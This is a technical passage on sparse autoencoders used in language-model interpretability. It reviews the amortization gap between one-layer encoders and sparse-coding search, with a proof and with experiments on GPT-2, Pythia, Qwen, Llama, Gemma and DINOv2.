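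Gregor and LeCun made artificial films by moving a window of 20 × 20 pixels across still photographs in a random direction, by 1 to 2 pixels, and extracting three frames. They learned 400 first-layer units and 100 invariant units. Many invariant units came to connect edges of similar orientation and frequency at different positions, and responded to an edge over a wider range of positions than first-layer units did. A high β gave each unit's range sharp boundaries, while a lower β made the ranges overlap and the responses change more smoothly.

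These films were made only by sliding windows across still images, so the model could learn from their motion to tolerate shifts but not rotation or changes in lighting. It could also learn invariance without motion. In a test on single artificial images, each containing parallel lines in one of four orientations, the model learned four active invariant units, one for each orientation, because lines of the same orientation appeared together.

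Unlike the PSD models, this model has no encoder. Gregor and LeCun describe inference as fast because FISTA can find the invariant code with a guaranteed rate of convergence, but every film still requires a search for each frame's code and another for the invariant code.

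## Do today's sparse autoencoders pay the same price?

A linear classifier can undo many of an encoder's mistakes because it only needs weighted sums of the code. Mistakes matter more in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers now use to study neural networks. These researchers interpret individual code units, so a false activation can suggest that a network represents something it doesn't. SAEs have the same kind of one-layer encoder as PSD and make the same kind of mistake. Experiments since 2024 suggest that they also learn worse dictionaries because they train without a search.

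A language model represents each token (a word or word fragment) as a vector of numbers, called activations, at every layer. Individual activations are hard to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the network stores more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction, with only a few active at once. If so, an activation vector x is approximately a sparse combination of atoms, Dz, and finding the active features is a sparse coding problem.

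### PSD with an infinite prediction weight

When PSD's prediction weight α is infinite, the code z has to equal the encoder's output f(x), and the objective becomes

‖x − Df(x)‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The standard SAE minimizes this objective with the encoder f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Unlike PSD's tanh, this encoder produces exact zeros. A unit with a negative offset stays at zero until its filter's response exceeds a threshold, so the encoder amounts to a soft threshold for nonnegative codes. In Gregor and LeCun's tests, replacing tanh with a soft threshold removed more than half of the prediction error. But a soft threshold doesn't let units compete. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard SAE computes all unit activations in parallel, so activating one unit can't weaken the evidence for a similar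 one.

Newer SAEs change the threshold. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest responses. JumpReLU SAEs keep a response unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, which avoids the shrinkage that a soft threshold causes. Both still compute every response from the input alone.

Training without a search also makes it easier for units to stop activating. ReLU is flat below zero, so an inactive unit gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, and a unit that is off for every input can stay off permanently. Ranzato had the same concern about threshold encoders in 2009. A search can activate any unit whose atom matches the residual well enough, whatever the encoder predicts.

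Today's SAEs also have much larger dictionaries than PSD did. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues measured PSD's prediction error on a code that was 1.4 times overcomplete. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained an SAE with 16,896 units on 768-dimensional activations, making it 22 times overcomplete. They also cite an SAE with 16 million units for GPT-4. In 2008, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues recommended a finite α for highly overcomplete codes. Today's SAEs therefore omit the search in the setting where PSD's inventors found it most useful.

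### Why one layer can't recover every code

O'Neill and colleagues prove that no one-layer encoder of the form ReLU(Wx) can recover every sparse code that a sparse search can recover from the activation vector x. They consider N possible features, of which at most K are active at once, where K is at least 2. The true code z has N entries, and x = Dz has M entries, where M < N. They assume that M is at least K log(N/K) and that D approximately preserves the lengths of sparse codes. Under such conditions, compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that z can be found from x.

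For positive coefficients, the proof has four steps:

1. Before the ReLU, the encoder computes Wx = WDz. Write A for the N × N matrix WD. Since D compresses the code into M dimensions, the rank of A is at most M.
2. Suppose only feature i is active, with coefficient s. Unit i has to output s, so Aᵢᵢ must equal 1. Every other unit has to output zero, so the other entries in column i of A can't be positive.
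3. Now suppose feature j is also active, with coefficient t. Because the encoder is linear before the ReLU, the two contributions add up, and unit i receives s + Aᵢⱼt. It still has to output s, so Aᵢⱼ must be zero.
4. The same holds for every pair of features, so A must be the identity matrix, which has rank N. This contradicts the first step, because N is greater than M.

These steps don't use the assumptions from compressed sensing. Those assumptions ensure that other methods can recover the true code, so the failure is due to the encoder.

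Three atoms in a plane, each of length one and 120 degrees apart, show why the second feature matters. The inner product of any two atoms is −0.5. If W = Dᵀ, the first atom alone produces (1, −0.5, −0.5) before the ReLU and the correct code, (1, 0, 0), after it. The encoder also encodes each of the other two atoms correctly. But if the input is the first atom plus half of the second, the values before the ReLU are (0.75, 0, −0.75), so the encoder outputs (0.75, 0, 0) instead of the true code, (1, 0.5, 0). A search over nonnegative codes with at most two active units would find the true code, because no other such code reconstructs this input.

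### What the theorem leaves open

The proof covers encoders without offsets, but O'Neill and colleagues write that the result extends to encoders with them. Step 3 shows why. With an offset bᵢ, unit i receives Aᵢᵢs + bᵢ when feature i is active alone, and Aᵢᵢs + Aᵢⱼt + bᵢ when feature j is also active. Both must equal s, so Aᵢⱼ must again be zero. When only feature j is active, unit i therefore receives only bᵢ, which can't be positive because the unit must stay off. Aᵢᵢ must then be positive, so A is a diagonal matrix of rank N, as before.

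More importantly, the theorem is limited to exact recovery of every sparse code. An encoder fails this test whether it gets one rare combination slightly wrong or every combination badly wrong, so the theorem doesn't give the size of the amortization gap.

The size of the gap also depends on how it is defined. O'Neill and colleagues compare the encoder's output with the true code. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, instead measure how far the sparse coding objective at the encoder's code is above its minimum. The two definitions can disagree. If a dictionary contains the same atom twice, splitting an optimal code's coefficient evenly between the copies doesn't change the objective. The gap is then zero by the second definition, but not by the first if the true code uses only one copy.

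Other researchers have proved that one-layer ReLU autoencoders can recover most sparse codes with high probability. According to O'Neill and colleagues, these proofs assume that the codes come from a suitable random distribution and that the encoder starts close to the true dictionary, and they guarantee only approximate coefficients.

An example shows how both kinds of result can be true. Suppose ten features are active, each with a coefficient of 1, and each one's atom overlaps an inactive unit's atom by +0.05 or −0.05. If the signs are random, the ten contributions mostly cancel. A threshold of 0.45 keeps the inactive unit off unless all ten signs are positive, which happens about once in a thousand cases, but an adversary could always choose a combination of features that activates it. The active units also interfere with one another, so their coefficients are slightly wrong.

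The theorem doesn't apply to encoders with several steps, such as LISTA, because they can correct their first estimate.

### Tests with known features

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active in each example. They matched each true feature to a learned unit and averaged the absolute correlation between their coefficients over all pairs. The score is 1 if every pair is perfectly correlated.

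In the first experiment, encoders were trained directly on the true codes, which separates the encoder's limits from any problem with the dictionary. With only 16 features, the SAE's one-layer encoder could not learn to identify them as well as a two-layer encoder with 1,024 hidden units, which scored about 0.1 higher. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time.

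In the second test, the encoders had to learn from the reconstruction error but could use the true dictionary. The two-layer encoders again did better than the SAE, by nearly 10%. A search that started from the SAE's codes did best.

In the third test, every method had to learn both the codes and the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues used 1,024 training examples and repeated the experiment five times. The SAE and the two-layer encoder now scored similarly, and searching over the trained SAE's dictionary barely helped. Full sparse coding, which also searched while learning the dictionary, scored over 10% higher than the other methods. Its atoms also matched the true ones about 10% better than the SAE's did.

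Sparse coding kept its advantage over the SAE for almost all the tested numbers of features and dimensions. The advantage was larger where compressed sensing predicts that the codes are recoverable, as expected if the encoder is what limits the SAE. It was smaller when some features were much more common than others, which is probably more realistic for language models.

Some of the difference may come from how they generated the data. They drew the active coefficients from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU unit can't output negative numbers, but their sparse coding search could. If the encoders ended in a ReLU, as in the theorem, this put the encoders at a disadvantage unrelated to competition between units. It could also affect the comparison between the SAE and the search with the true dictionary, but not the comparison between the SAE and the two-layer encoder,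 since both have the same kind of output.

### How an encoder can spoil the dictionary

The second and third tests suggest that part of the problem comes from the dictionary. Searching for the sparse codes helped when the dictionary had the correct atoms but barely helped when the atoms came from a trained SAE.

An SAE learns its atoms from the encoder's codes, so the atoms can adapt to the encoder's mistakes. Suppose two features have directions a and b, and the encoder outputs (1, 0.5) for a and (0, 1) for b, falsely activating unit 2 on a. The decoder can still rebuild both inputs exactly if its atoms are a − 0.5b and b, because the −0.5b in the first atom cancels the false activation. Searching for a better code with these atoms can't correct the mistake, since (1, 0.5) is now the only code that rebuilds a exactly.

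Sparse coding avoids this by removing most false activations before it updates the atoms. PSD partly avoids it because its search can reduce a false prediction before each update. This fits Ranzato's finding that highly overcomplete codes need the search during training.

However, O'Neill and colleagues write that they did not use advanced methods such as matching pursuit to search the SAE's dictionary, so the third test may underestimate what a search can recover. They also found that a standard dictionary learning program with a more efficient search did better than their own versions of all the methods, including sparse coding. The differences between their simple versions may not carry over to well-tuned ones.

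### A comparison on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three models, each with 16,896 units, on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text. The first was an SAE with a one-layer encoder, the second had a two-layer encoder with 8,448 hidden units, and the third found its codes with 100 steps of an iterative search.

To score interpretability, they randomly chose 500 units per model. GPT-4o explained each unit based on the tokens that activated it most strongly and the unit's effect on the network's output. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the unit. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of actual activations that were predicted.

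| Encoder | Normalized reconstruction error | Average active units | Dead units | Median interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Two layers | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative search | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The two-layer encoder did better than the SAE on both measures, with lower error and fewer active units. The iterative search had the highest error, but it used about half as many units as the SAE. That count excludes coefficients below 0.00001, because the search left tiny values instead of exact zeros in almost all units. The table doesn't show whether the search or the SAE would be more accurate at equal sparsity.

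O'Neill and colleagues did not tune the iterative method for an experiment of this size, and they consider this a likely reason for its low interpretability score. They can't explain why the two-layer encoder did so much better than the SAE. With 500 units per model, the difference is probably not due to chance. However, the test statistic they report, 1,856, is above 1,499, the maximum possible for 1,500 separate scores, so the analysis either used several scores per unit or contains an error. The comparison also covers only one layer of a small language model.

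The stronger encoders need much more computation. The SAE's encoder takes about 13 million multiplications per token, and the two-layer encoder takes about 149 million. If each step of the search multiplies by the dictionary twice, 100 steps take about 2.6 billion, or 200 times as many as the SAE's encoder.

### Features that the network might not use

Some researchers prefer simple encoders not only for their speed but also because a more powerful encoder might find features that the network itself doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues trace this concern to a 2023 paper by Trenton Bricken and colleagues. Each part of a language model reads the activations through matrix multiplications followed by fairly simple operations, so the next layer may be unable to detect a feature that takes a hundred steps of search to find. The feature would then describe a pattern in the activations without explaining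 the network's behaviour.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that limiting the encoder to one layer is too strict. The activations result from many rounds of computation, they argue, so a more complex encoder may be appropriate. A stronger encoder can also keep the linear decoder, which researchers need to steer a model by adding an atom to its activations. Their two-layer encoder found units that were easier to interpret, which is evidence against the concern that stronger encoders produce unnatural features.

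The interpretability scores aren't conclusive, because a unit can follow an easily described pattern in the text even if the network never uses it. Stronger evidence would come from changing a feature's coefficient and checking whether the network's output changes as expected.

How many features a network can use depends on how it reads its own activations. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovering a million possible features with 100 active at once takes about 920 dimensions if the recovery is nonlinear and about 20,000 if it is linear, leaving out constant factors. A typical language model has a few thousand dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear. If its later layers can only read features linearly, it can't use a million features with 100 active at once, and a search might find more features than the network does. If several layers together can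 perform something like a search, a one-layer encoder might miss features that the network uses.

### Searching over the dictionaries of TopK SAEs

In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with a search while keeping their dictionaries. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, did the same with TopK SAEs, using a method called orthogonal matching pursuit. It starts with an empty code and repeats three operations:

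1. Find the atom that best matches the residual.
2. Add it to the set of active atoms.
3. Recompute the coefficients of all active atoms to rebuild the input as accurately as possible, and update the residual.

After k rounds, the code has k active units, as many as the TopK encoder allows. The search includes explaining away because each new atom has to match what the earlier atoms left unexplained.

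On activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, the search lowered the reconstruction error by 15 to 25% in every setting that Mendoza-Smith tried. He then tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. He put the reconstructions back into the network in place of the original activations and measured how well it still predicted the next token. A score of 100% means that the network predicts as well as it does with the original activations, and 0% means that it does no better than with the activations set to zero. These are some of the results with 64 active units:

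| Model | Dictionary | Trained encoder | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 16,384 atoms, 7 non-zero entries each | 82.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen | 16,384 atoms, 102 non-zero entries each | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| Qwen | 816 ordinary atoms | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Llama | 16,384 atoms, 7 non-zero entries each | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama | 16,384 atoms, 102 non-zero entries each | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| Llama | 816 ordinary atoms | 87.3% | 88.0% |

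The search did better with every dictionary, but the large gains came with unusual ones. To save storage, Mendoza-Smith allowed each atom only a few non-zero entries out of 2,048 and used the transposed dictionary as the encoder's filters. An encoder that can't learn its own filters can reduce false activations only through its threshold. In Gregor and LeCun's experiments on digits, an encoder that copied its filters from the dictionary was far less accurate than one that learned them. The large gains therefore probably overstate the gap between a standard SAE's encoder and the search.

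The ordinary dictionaries probably understate it. They had separate encoder weights, but with only 816 atoms for 2,048 dimensions they were not overcomplete, so their atoms did not have to overlap as much. The search gained only 0.7 percentage points with either model.

An SAE with 16,384 ordinary atoms and its usual encoder scored 98.3% on the same layer of Qwen and 95.8% on Llama. Both scores are higher than any that the search reached with the restricted dictionaries, so in this experiment a better dictionary more than made up for a simpler encoder.

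The encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second on one graphics processor, and the search processed 13,000. This 140-fold difference is similar to the one between PSD's encoder and feature-sign search. Mendoza-Smith recommends the trained encoder for live use and the search for offline analysis with the most compressed dictionaries.

### Familiar features in new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether SAEs detect familiar features in new combinations. They generated data with known features and restricted which ones could appear together. Feature 1 was active only alongside features from the first half of the list in training, and only alongside features from the second half in the test. An encoder can learn to infer feature 1 partly from the features that accompany it in training, which fails in the test.

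They compared four kinds of SAE: ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and a version whose encoder runs matching pursuit. That encoder selects one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution, so the theorem about one-layer encoders doesn't apply to it. But unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, it never revises a coefficient. Suppose two atoms have an overlap of 0.5 and the true coefficients are 1 and 0.8. The encoder selects the first atom and gives it a coefficient of 1.4, because part of the second atom points in the same direction. It then gives the second atom only 0.6.

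A FISTA search with the true dictionary solved the problem almost perfectly. A simple classifier using its codes was about 97% accurate at telling whether feature 1 had a coefficient above 0.5 in the new combinations, for problems with 50 to 10,000 features. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the same search with the SAEs' dictionaries, it did not recover the true codes meaningfully better than the SAEs' own encoders, and many of the learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. Starting the search from the encoder's output didn't fix this, because the starting point mainly affects how long the search takes.

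Learning the dictionary with a search helped on small problems. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 active, the correlation with the true codes rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the number of training examples reached 1,000. More data did not bring the SAEs up to that level. But with 10,000 features, the search-based method's correlation fell to about 0.3. With 5,000 features, it recovered the codes about as poorly as the SAEs, because its dictionary atoms were wrong too. Full sparse coding is therefore not yet proven to fix the problem at the scale of today's SAEs.

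The group also compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. They trained classifiers on 16,384-unit codes to sort texts by topic, sentiment and other properties. Average accuracy was 95.8% with codes from a search that used its own learned dictionary, 94.6% with TopK SAE codes, and 95.6% with the original activations. The search codes did better than the SAE codes on all eight datasets. Classifiers made just over a quarter more mistakes with the SAE codes than with the search codes, about the same relative increase that Gregor and LeCun found for one-layer encoders on MNIST. But the dictionaries also differed, so the encoder may not account for the whole increase. On Pythia-70M, the three accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other.

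### Whether the results agree

Searching over a trained SAE's dictionary clearly helped in Mendoza-Smith's experiments but hardly at all in the third test by O'Neill and colleagues or in the tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Mendoza-Smith measured how well the codes rebuild the activations, which his search is designed to improve. The other two groups measured whether the codes match the true features, and a search can't find a feature if no atom points in its direction.

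Both groups that knew the true features found that a search works very well with the right dictionary. The encoder is therefore a limit, but removing it from a finished SAE may help little if the dictionary has already adapted to it. None of these experiments can be compared directly with PSD's 49% error, which measured the distance between predicted and exact codes. The size of this gap in the large SAEs now in use remains uncertain.

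### Better reconstructions and better features

Mencattini and colleagues question whether lowering the SAE objective would make the features more useful. They argue that, with a fixed number of active units, the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error can have atoms that mix unrelated concepts. A search that minimizes the usual objective more accurately could therefore improve reconstruction without making the units more interpretable.

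They study DINOv2, a vision model that divides an image into patches and computes an activation vector for each. A standard SAE encodes every patch separately. Randomly rearranging the patches of an image would not change the value of the SAE's objective, so the objective does not favor a unit that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces of it. In practice, SAEs often split a region of grass or a painting among several units.

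The group's alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each code into two parts. It estimates the first part from the neighbouring patches, subtracts the resulting reconstruction, and encodes what remains as the second. The training objective rewards agreement between neighbouring patches in the first part and contrast in the second. The second part therefore benefits from one step of explaining away, though the group introduced the design to represent local details, not to close the amortization gap.

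To test the features on photographs, Mencattini and colleagues found the unit that best detected each labelled category, such as grass, and compared its F1 score with that of a linear classifier trained on the labels. For TopK SAEs, Spatial-SAE raised the average from 57.5% to 65.4% of the classifier's score, even though its reconstructions were worse, especially for details that change sharply from one patch to the next. In all 300 comparisons on artificial data with known concepts, the TopK version of Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than the standard SAE but had a higher reconstruction error. With JumpReLU, however, Spatial-SAE improved both the reconstruction and the recovery of the active concepts in every comparison, so the two goals don't always conflict.
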